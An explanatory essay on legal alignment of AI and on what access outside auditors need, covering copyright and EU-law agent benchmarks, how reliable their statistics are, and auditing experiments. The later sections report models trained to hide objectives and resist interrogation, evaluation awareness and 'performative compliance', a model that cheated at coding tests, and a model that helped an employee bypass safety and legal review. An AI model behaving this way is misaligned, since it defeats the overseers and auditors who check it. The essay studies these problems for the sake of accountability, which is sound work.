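# Access to AI models and data for checking whether AI systems comply with the law

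## Legal alignment, regulation and why outsiders need access

Legal alignment is the effort to design artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that their own conduct follows legal rules, principles and methods. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field concerned with how AI systems ought to behave and how engineers can make them behave that way. At present, the companies that build AI systems mostly decide how the systems ought to behave, and they set this out in documents they write themselves. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the young field of legal alignment and argue that law should have a larger role, because in a working democracy legislatures and courts make law in public and are accountable for it. They treat compliance with the law as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal and some laws are unjust.

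A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. If a legally aligned coding agent is asked to build a website, it checks the licences of the photographs it finds, and it leaves out the ones it has no right to copy or asks for permission. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books hotel rooms. Legal alignment would stop it from getting a cheaper rate by hacking the booking system or blackmailing the hotelier, even if the customer wouldn't mind.

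Neither agent can technically break the law, because current law does not treat AI systems as persons with legal duties. Kolt and colleagues instead ask what the law would require if a human did the same thing. A "violation" in a test of an AI system therefore means conduct that the rule would forbid to a person. A court would still have to decide who, if anyone, is liable for it.

### Two different kinds of compliance

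AI regulation places duties on the people and organisations that develop models or put systems into use. Those who put systems into use, called deployers, include employers, cities and online platforms. For the website-building agent, Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule requiring providers to test their agents for infringement at regular intervals and publish the results. The agent's refusal to copy the photographs is legal alignment, and the provider's duty to test is regulation. Engineers can build a law-abiding agent without any new statute, and a company can comply with the testing rule even if its published results show that its agent often infringes copyright.

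Checking whether AI complies with the law can mean checking the system's conduct, such as whether it copies protected works, discriminates against applicants or leaks personal data. It can also mean checking the company, often for compliance with AI regulation, such as whether it kept the required documentation, commissioned the required audit or posted the required notice.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 63* page, classifying a system as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not indicate that using it is lawful under other EU or national law, such as data protection law. An employer could therefore hold a complete and accurate file on its hiring software while the software unlawfully rejects older applicants. An employer could also use fair software but lack the file.

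The evidence needed also differs. An inspector can often tell whether a company completed its paperwork by reading it. Someone checking whether the system discriminates has to examine what it does, to whom, and on what instructions, and a legal power to demand documents may help very little with that.

### How regulation could help

Kolt and colleagues see legal alignment and regulation as mutually supportive, largely because of access. Nobody can improve a system's compliance, or vouch for it, without measuring it. Researchers have started to measure compliance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One example, *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), needs only a public interface. But the result of such a test depends on things the company holds.

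Outsiders checking whether an AI system complies with the law need access to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before any user writes to it. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), just telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can, in some cases, increase its compliance. So the same model may behave lawfully in one company's product and unlawfully in another's, and an outsider who tests the model without either system prompt would learn little about either product. Companies have no general duty to show outsiders their system prompts, though regulation could create one.

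This is a fairly modest claim. Kolt and colleagues do not say that evaluation must wait for legislation, and they insist that legal alignment does not replace rules that make companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

Their first concrete proposal would give outsiders who study legal alignment a right to see the system prompt and the model specification, the document in which a developer describes how it intends its model to behave. Companies could redact trade secrets. The right would cover the versions used in production, which is sensible because a published specification is of little use to an evaluator if the product follows a different one.

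Companies would also have to let outsiders see their legal data and legal design decisions, such as which country's law a system should follow. That could be the law where the user, the servers or the developer is located, or where the affected person lives. An agent that copies a photograph may be acting lawfully under one country's exceptions but infringing copyright in another. An evaluator who doesn't know which law the developer chose can't tell whether the agent malfunctioned or behaved as designed. A further proposal, to register models and identify individual systems, would make it easier to monitor how they engage with the law across the whole market.

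The remaining proposals concern oversight:

- Developers and deployers would test their systems for legal alignment before release and monitor them afterwards, with independent third parties taking part and the results made public.
- Companies would present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, that a system reaches an adequate level of legal alignment.
- In high-risk domains, a company would need a certificate from a government body, or from an assessor that the government has approved, before deploying certain systems.
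- Somebody would collect reports of real incidents in which AI systems acted unlawfully, and of the harm that followed.

Tests, safety cases and certificates give outsiders conclusions rather than the raw material that disclosure provides. A certificate is weak evidence of compliance if the assessor never saw the production system prompt, so the oversight proposals depend on the disclosure proposals.

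Kolt and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of their proposals contain mechanisms, such as mandatory legal alignment testing and transparency about legal data, that are absent from prominent US and EU regulations. This is generally true, but two pieces of EU law come close to including such mechanisms.

One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies may sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the European Commission's AI Office the model specification and system prompt of their most powerful models, as Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. That is nearly the first item on the list above. However, Chan argues that the requirement is meant to let the AI Office judge "systemic risks", such as loss of control over a model or help with weapons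 of mass destruction. On that reading, a developer only has to include the intended behaviour that matters for those risks, and could leave out its instructions on copyright or consumer law. Chan also thinks the code probably doesn't cover the system prompts of other companies that build products on the model. The documents go to a regulator, and researchers have no right to see them.

The other is a power for public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality law. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, these bodies can request documentation on certain high-risk systems, and can ask for technical testing if the documentation is not enough. The EU has since amended the article, but the newer wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page still limits access to what an authority needs for its mandate. The power allows certain authorities,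 but no one else, to examine how a system behaves.

### Why a developer's own tests do not settle the matter

A company could reply that it tests its own systems and knows them better than any outsider. Some developers also have a financial reason to want agents that don't infringe copyright. Kolt and colleagues point out that these developers have promised to defend their customers against certain third-party claims over what their AI systems do.

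But a developer also has reasons not to check thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers competing on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own products are too risky to release. This can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. The paper is about safety and security, but the same conflict arises in legal compliance. There, a company also has a reason to avoid carefully documenting its system's infringements, because plaintiffs could use the records as evidence against it.

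Companies' public reports also rarely give outsiders enough detail to establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues note that even when outside assessors get access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Developers acting in good faith can also miss problems. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its internal evaluations "generally looked good", and that the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Flattery isn't illegal, so this is only an analogy, but OpenAI did admit that its own tests had missed a behaviour that appeared in the released product.

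A test can also stop working when developers or models know about it. Kolt and colleagues worry that developers who tune their systems to score well on legal benchmarks may unintentionally steer them towards violations that are harder to detect. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) uses the term "performative compliance" for AI agents that look law-abiding under evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens. A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, whether the company or an outsider runs it. Evidence from ordinary use helps, but only the company has the usage logs that record what users asked a deployed system and what it answered or did.

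Finally, audit results go out of date because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Internal tests still have some value. Brundage and colleagues say, roughly, that a company lacks the credibility to assess its own systems, and that independent assessors have that credibility but often lack the company's access. It is hard to make a company's own assessments credible, but a law can at least order the company to give outsiders access.

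### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four kinds, and each suits a different type of legal question.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. This is enough to measure the violation rate, which could be the share of a hundred website-building tasks in which a coding agent uses photographs it has no licence for.

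Grey-box access adds a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. For example, an auditor could give a hiring model two applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The model may answer "invite" both times but assign a higher probability of rejection to one applicant, and that difference would decide a closer case.

White-box access is full access to a model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), with the ability to retrain it. Retraining can reveal abilities that don't appear in normal use. For example, an investigator could retrain a model to test whether it can still reproduce long passages of a copyrighted book after being trained to refuse such requests.

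Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, system prompts, internal test results and usage logs. It can help outsiders find out whether a book was in the training data and whether the developer had a licence for it, or how many people the deployed system turned down in a given month and who they were.

In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, white-box access allows nearly every technique for attacking or analyzing a model, but it does not allow an evaluation of the data. Someone with a complete copy of the weights still does not have the training set, the contracts behind it, or the logs. The four kinds of access are therefore not successive levels, and for many legal questions a modest amount of outside-the-box access is more useful than the whole model.

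### Depth, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) break down an outside evaluator's access into three dimensions. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Model information covers training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's internal evaluations and its safety measures. The third dimension is time, which people tend to forget. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

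The dimensions affect one another. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read it. One dimension also cannot fully replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour) is very hard to find just by querying the model, even for someone who has the full dataset. Charnock and colleagues use the three dimensions to define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

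| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, plus the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, model specification, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: output probabilities, control over sampling, retraining on the evaluator's own data | Run-time settings, tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
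| AL3 | White-box: the model's internal states, retraining with a custom objective, direct access to filters | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum that the EU code requires and AL2 clearly achievable for today's leading companies. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies now provide. Even so, a one-week evaluation falls short of the lowest level in the table.

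The vocabulary is useful, but it was designed for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test the worst a model could do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. That is why even AL1 includes versions of the model without safety training. Legal questions are usually about how a deployed system behaves when it is interacting with real people, with its filters on and its deployer's instructions in place, so tests of a stripped-down model provide little evidence for answering them.

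The order of the levels also suits legal investigations poorly. At AL1 and AL2, evaluators get information about the training data that mostly concerns excluded sources and "dual-use" topics, meaning knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A novelist who wants to know whether the developer trained on her book would probably need AL3, which also includes a lot of white-box access she has no use for. No level includes usage logs. The scheme also covers only what a developer gives an evaluator, but the employer or city that runs a system often holds the evidence a legal investigation needs most: its own instructions to the model, the data on the people it assessed, and the record of what happened to them.

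## Testing AI agents for copyright infringement through public interfaces

An outsider can learn quite a lot about how an AI agent treats copyright using only a public interface. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave 11 models a folder of photographs and ordinary commercial work, then counted how often each model picked a photograph it had no right to use. Seven models were proprietary and four were open-weights, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hui and colleagues ran the open-weights models on their own machines, but used them as black boxes like the rest.

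### The tasks and the scoring

The agent has to choose one image from a folder of 200 for the banner of a hiking website, a line of T-shirts and caps, or the cover slide of an investor presentation. Half are public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half belong to DepositPhotos, a commercial stock library. Software matched each park photograph with a stock photograph of similar content and visual quality, and human reviewers then removed any pair with a visible watermark or an obvious mismatch. The reliable way to tell the two kinds apart is to read the copyright notice in the metadata attached to each file.

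The folder always contains a suitable public-domain image, so an agent can complete every task without infringing copyright.

Hui and colleagues wrote four versions of each request:

- a neutral one that doesn't mention copyright
- one that asks the agent to choose an image it can use under US copyright law
- a hurried one
- a hurried one that also tells the agent not to worry about copyright

They ran each combination of model, task, prompt and folder set-up 240 times. The violation rate is

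VR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

where n is the number of runs, and V is 1 for a run in which the agent chose at least one restricted image and 0 otherwise. An agent that picked at random would score 50%, which is worth remembering when reading the results.

### What the agents did

Hui and colleagues also gave the tasks to 176 people, without telling them beforehand that the study was about copyright. These are the violation rates for the website task, in per cent:

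| | Neutral | Told to respect copyright | Hurried | Hurried, told not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6 | 10.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick (open) | 45.0 | 18.3 | 47.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout (open) | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |

Under the neutral prompt, Llama-4-Scout did about as well as chance, and the best model was only about 12 points better. Adding one sentence about copyright cut every model's violation rate by more than half, which was a bigger difference than the choice of model made. The models could mostly find a lawful image when asked to, but mostly did not look for one otherwise.

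When the user told the agent not to worry about copyright, all seven proprietary models committed fewer violations than under the neutral prompt, and all four open-weights models committed more. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning copyright may have made the proprietary models more careful, while the open-weights models followed the user's instruction.

That can't be the whole explanation for Llama-4-Scout. An agent that ignored licences completely should have a violation rate near 50%, not 64.6%, so something seems to have made Llama-4-Scout favour the stock photographs. GPT-5.1's results were also odd in a version of the test without copyright metadata. Its violation rate was 48.5% under the neutral prompt, as expected, but only 19.2% when it was told to respect copyright. It must have had some other clue, and Hui and colleagues mention filenames as one possibility. The exact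 rates may therefore partly reflect quirks of the folder.

To find out why agents failed, Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45%, the agent never read the metadata. In about 25%, it read the notice but used a restricted image anyway, sometimes because it had lost track of which images it had already ruled out. In about 10%, the agent acknowledged the legal risk in its written reasoning but put the user's wishes first. The remaining failures had various causes, including agents referring to files that didn't exist.

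The models date from May 2024 to December 2025, and their developers have since released successors. Nobody seems to have published benchmark results for newer models, so 38.3% may not be the rate for current agents. The code and data are public, and because the testing is black-box, anyone who can pay for the queries could repeat it without a developer's permission.

### A broader test under EU law

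*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers copyright, data protection, scientific misconduct, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. The researchers wrote ten ordinary requests for each area and reworded them to make 600 in total. Each request goes to an agent that has a job at an imaginary EU organisation and a set of software tools. The test checks which settings the agent chooses when it uses the tools.

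In one example, a car insurer's agent has to summarise a dashcam video, including the relevant sounds. Its audio tool can detect horns, collisions or voices. Switching on voice detection counts as a violation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A computer can score this automatically, so nobody has to interpret the agent's prose.

The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, stayed within the rules in between 38.1% (Qwen3 14B) and 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the trials that counted. Unlike in the copyright experiment, adding the text of the relevant EU law to the system prompt, with an instruction to comply, made a negligible difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rate.

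The rest of the system prompt may be part of the reason. In the published data protection scenario, it includes instructions to use tools as comprehensively as possible and to call them without asking permission, which would push most agents towards collecting more data than they need. Lichkovski and colleagues also discarded trials in which the agent didn't call a required tool, leaving only about 30% of trials in the worst category. The scores are best read as a rough sign that agents often chose settings the rubric forbids.

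Lichkovski and colleagues keep five of the six categories private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scoring rules in those categories are legally sound.

### What a few hundred runs can establish

Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 38.3% comes from 92 violations in 240 runs. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.383 × 0.617 / 240) ≈ 0.06

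or about six percentage points either way. The true rate for that task and prompt is therefore probably between 32% and 44%. This is too imprecise to rank Claude 4.5 Opus above GPT-5.2, but easily precise enough to show that the copyright reminder worked.

The calculation covers only the randomness between repeated runs of one request with one folder, so more repetitions would not show what the agent does when someone asks for a music track. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, the interval for Qwen3 8B is 49.5% to 55.9% if every request is treated as independent, but 44.5% to 60.8% if the calculation accounts for many requests being variants of each other. Understating uncertainty is a common problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

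When n tests produce no violations, a different formula is needed to estimate how high the true violation rate could be. If that rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with no violations. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Each combination of task and prompt had only about 15 human participants, so the 0.0% for humans in the table is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. Across all three tasks, roughly one person in 45 picked a restricted image when told to respect copyright. People probably did better than most of the models under that prompt, but their lead over the best ones is uncertain.

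Even an agent that commits no violations in 3,000 tests could have a true violation rate of up to about 0.1%. If a company's service handles 10 million tasks a day, that would be up to 10,000 violations a day. *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, which examines how models handle copyrighted text shown to them as images, has a larger set of 50,000 cases. No violations in that many tests would reduce the maximum rate to 0.006%, or 600 violations a day.

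Developers could make larger tests possible by giving evaluators free queries and lifting limits on how many they may send. But usage logs are better for finding rare violations, because they cover the tasks people actually give the agent.

### The tested system may not be the deployed one

Hui and colleagues wrote their own two-sentence system prompt, beginning "You are a helpful agent". A company selling a web-design agent would write a much longer one, perhaps with a line about licences or about working fast. Either line could change the violation rate a lot, given how strongly the agents reacted to one sentence from a user.

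An agent's compliance also depends on the software around the model. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents against 847 rules drawn from data protection law, the EU AI Act, security standards and similar sources, while a simulated superior demanded quick results. GPT-4o complied 72.1% of the time when it worked alone and reasoned before each action, but 38.5% of the time in AutoGen, a framework that splits the work among several agents. AI agents generated the rules and scenarios, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a gap of over 30 points for the same model is too large to dismiss. *Copyright-Bench* also ran its models in AutoGen, so its results might not apply to products built differently.

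Many researchers test models through an API (application programming interface), the channel that companies provide for other software, while most of the public uses a chat website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions, using the same kinds of conversation through the API and the website. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website. With GPT-5, they were somewhat worse on the website. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results to estimate how a model behaves on the website.

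Test results can even depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small open model on subtly harmful medical advice and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. When the model reasoned first, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Deployers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and an outsider may not know when they have done so.

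Giving evaluators the production system prompt, tool configuration and settings would solve these problems. If a deployer doesn't share them, it could still let evaluators test the finished product at scale. They would then be testing the deployed system, even if they couldn't see inside it.

The system may also change after the test. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same policy questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. He found three changes in the services that shifted the answers but left little or no trace in the interface. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date, and its judgments changed on exactly those days.

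Testing the API repeatedly may not catch changes in how the web version behaves. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes asking Grok 4 to score a piece of pseudo-science in October 2025. On the web, its scores first ranged from 10 to 92, then settled between 70 and 75 two weeks later, with no documented change of version. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8.

None of these experiments concerned copyright, but a company can also change how its agent chooses photographs without announcing it. Evaluators would need a version number for the whole service, a log of changes, and continued access to the version they tested. Without these, someone who gets a different result six months later can't tell whether the first test was wrong or the company changed the system.

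### Models that recognise a test

Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best.

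This measures what models can detect when asked directly. It doesn't establish that they notice unprompted or act on what they detect. Kaplan cites one experiment in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. He also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so at least some professionals take the problem seriously.

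Hui and colleagues did not check whether their agents recognised the test. The test folder held 200 near-matching landscape photographs, each with a tidy copyright notice, which is not very realistic. A model that recognised the test might read the notices more carefully than usual. But Li and colleagues point out that it might also behave worse if it concluded that its actions had no real consequences. Test recognition is not a very plausible explanation for a violation rate of 38%. It would be a much bigger concern if a future model committed no violations, because the model might have complied only because it recognised the test.

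*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on the internal states of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. An auditor with access to a model's internals could use a similar detector to check whether the model distinguishes a copyright test from real use. As Li and colleagues note, outsiders can't do this with closed models. Usage logs would avoid the problem because they record real use rather than tests.

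### Who decides what counts as a violation

*Copyright-Bench* labels every image as either lawful or restricted, and leaves out situations where someone could plausibly claim fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. This approach is reasonable for a stock photograph on a commercial website. It would be much harder to label three paragraphs of a news article that an agent quotes in a critical commentary, because fair use depends on things like the purpose of the copying, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

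Even the stock photograph cases are ambiguous. Some agents read the copyright notice but used the image anyway, reasoning that the user must already have the rights because the image was in their project folder. Hui and colleagues count this as a mistake, but in a real design firm the agents would often be correct, since firms buy stock photographs to use them. Checking the deployer's licence records would settle the question, but examining the model's weights would not help.

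The data protection labels in *EU-Agent-Bench* are more debatable. In one request, an insurer wants to confirm that a claimant, who has agreed to facial analysis, was in the car. The scoring rule still counts reading number plates as unlawful, but an insurer might well have a lawful reason to do this after a crash. Lichkovski and colleagues concede that the GDPR allows processing for legitimate interests or to fulfil a contract. Their scores are better understood as the share of trials in which the agent avoided settings that could be illegal.

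Legal experts also disagree about such labels. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) collected expert ratings of whether 120 fictional AI systems complied with particular articles of the EU AI Act. Three legal experts rated the description of each system from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. The experts were judging paperwork rather than an agent's conduct, and some were still law students, but the disagreement would not have been visible if only one expert had rated each description.

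To resolve these disputes, evaluators need the facts that legality depends on, such as the licence, the consent or the purpose of the processing. Those facts are mostly in the deployer's files, so more access to the model would not settle the disputes. Where the law is unsettled, evaluators could have several lawyers label each case, then report the violation rate with and without the cases the lawyers disagree on.

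## Experiments on what deeper access adds to an audit

An auditor limited to a public interface can measure violations only in the tasks they think to try. Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but they can't rule out one that appears only when, say, the user mentions a particular employer. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since language models often give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer.

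White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internals as well as its answers. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect cases in which it seems not to. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers. An auditor could test a hiring model in the same way for the applicant's ethnicity. A classifier that does better than chance is weaker evidence that the model uses ethnicity, because the activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output.

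In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, mainly because it produces evidence about the model itself. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices such as the architecture and learning algorithm, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone whether the finished model discriminates. If the auditor sees the model reject an applicant, the rejection can be attributed to the model. Black-box tests also keep the company's code and data private, can cover situations that haven't arisen yet, and still work after the developer redesigns the model.

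Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. GPT-4o behaved quite differently through the API and on the ChatGPT website, and a single sentence about copyright changed what coding agents did. Cen and Alur do accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. They still disagree about how often deeper access reveals something that queries miss. Casper and colleagues survey research on attacks and model internals, but they don't compare audits of the same system at different levels of access.

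### A model with a concealed objective

One way to test what deeper access adds to an audit is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, whether or not that helped the user. Reward models score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement.

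*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked and repeats it on an open model. First, the model trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Next, Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit the biases and hide this. In the replication, a last round of training taught the model to resist interrogation. The rebuilt model also exploited five biases described only in the synthetic documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

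Four teams of people then investigated the original model without knowing its secret, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

This supports Casper and colleagues only weakly, because just one team was limited to the API, and another team with the same access might have done better. The result also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the data. The data was unusually revealing because it contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. An auditor who noticed the odd film recommendations could have searched the data for them and found an explanation. Real companies' training sets seldom contain descriptions of their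 models' flaws.

Black-box methods also had some success against the original model. When the researchers had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. Both methods essentially failed on the rebuilt model. On that model, Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents about biases. They didn't hold a new contest, so they don't know whether an auditing team would have spotted the feature or understood it.

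### 56 models with hidden behaviours

The results of *AuditBench*, a larger test, suggest the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to act as a fictitious product, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with certain topics or users. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

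For each behaviour, the researchers trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 documents describing it. They then used two methods, separately, to train each version not to confess. One method trained it to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, this produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

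The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run it could chat with the model and write its system prompt, and it had at most one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any of them was right, which is a lenient standard. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, at 58.0%, had the model continue raw text without any chat format, while a second AI model wrote dozens of varied openings for it to continue. Tools that did the same with invented user messages (53.2%) or with forced openings to the model's replies (51.6%) came next. All three count as black-box tools. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, AI models that describe activations in words, and steering, which means altering the activations to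 push the model towards, for example, honesty. Their value depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, against ordinary chat | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% | Text continuation reached 86.6% |
| Documents | Penalties | 3.5 points worse | Text continuation reached 82.6% |
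| Conversations | Imitation | About the same, near 34% | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Penalties | 3.8 points worse | No tool of either kind gained more than 2.1 points |

Extra access can make an audit worse. A tool that steered the model towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues plausibly explain that steering often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

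The model that favoured Anthropic researchers is the closest thing in the benchmark to unlawful discrimination. None of the white-box tools helped the agent identify the favouritism, but a black-box method did. When the agent had the model invent user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

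However, the label "black-box" is slightly misleading. The ordinary chat tools resemble what most companies' APIs offer. But to make the model continue raw text or invent the user's side of the conversation, an auditor must control the format of the model's input, which a chat service may not allow. The tools that scored above 35.5% needed more than a normal account, which a regulator who read only the headline result could miss.

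### Why both results can be right

The teams that succeeded in the Anthropic game had both activations and searchable training data, whereas the *AuditBench* agent had activations but no training data. *AuditBench* is therefore evidence against certain tools for reading and steering a model's internals, but it provides little evidence about outside-the-box access.

The auditors also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in early 2026, and it often used its tools badly. It never called a simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where it had one. In audits of a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A skilled person might have investigated those features.

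Better tools can also improve audit results. In *AuditBench*, the honesty-steering tool found the behaviour in about 35 to 39% of runs on the models trained on documents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83 to 91% on the same models with an improved version of the tool, roughly the same as the best black-box tool. A law that chose the kind of access based on which tools worked best in early 2026 would therefore already be out of date.

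The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results, perhaps more than anything else. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that results from interpretability tools depend strongly on the training method, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that how easily auditors can find a planted behaviour correlates with measures of its realism. Narrow training on a single quirk seems to leave unusually clear traces in a model's internals, so these experiments may overstate how well white-box tools work.

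Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent picked out unexpected responses and investigated them by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs caused the error. When the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

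The researchers then asked other AI models to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some of the predictors could use one of three tools for reading the target's activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. Changing the predictor didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. The tools often detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter activations, so their result doesn't cover steering.

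Their method of finding causes requires only the ability to query the model and edit the whole prompt. In one investigation, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". An outsider who couldn't see or change the system prompt would have struggled to find that cause, even with the model's weights.

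### Access, queries and the question being asked

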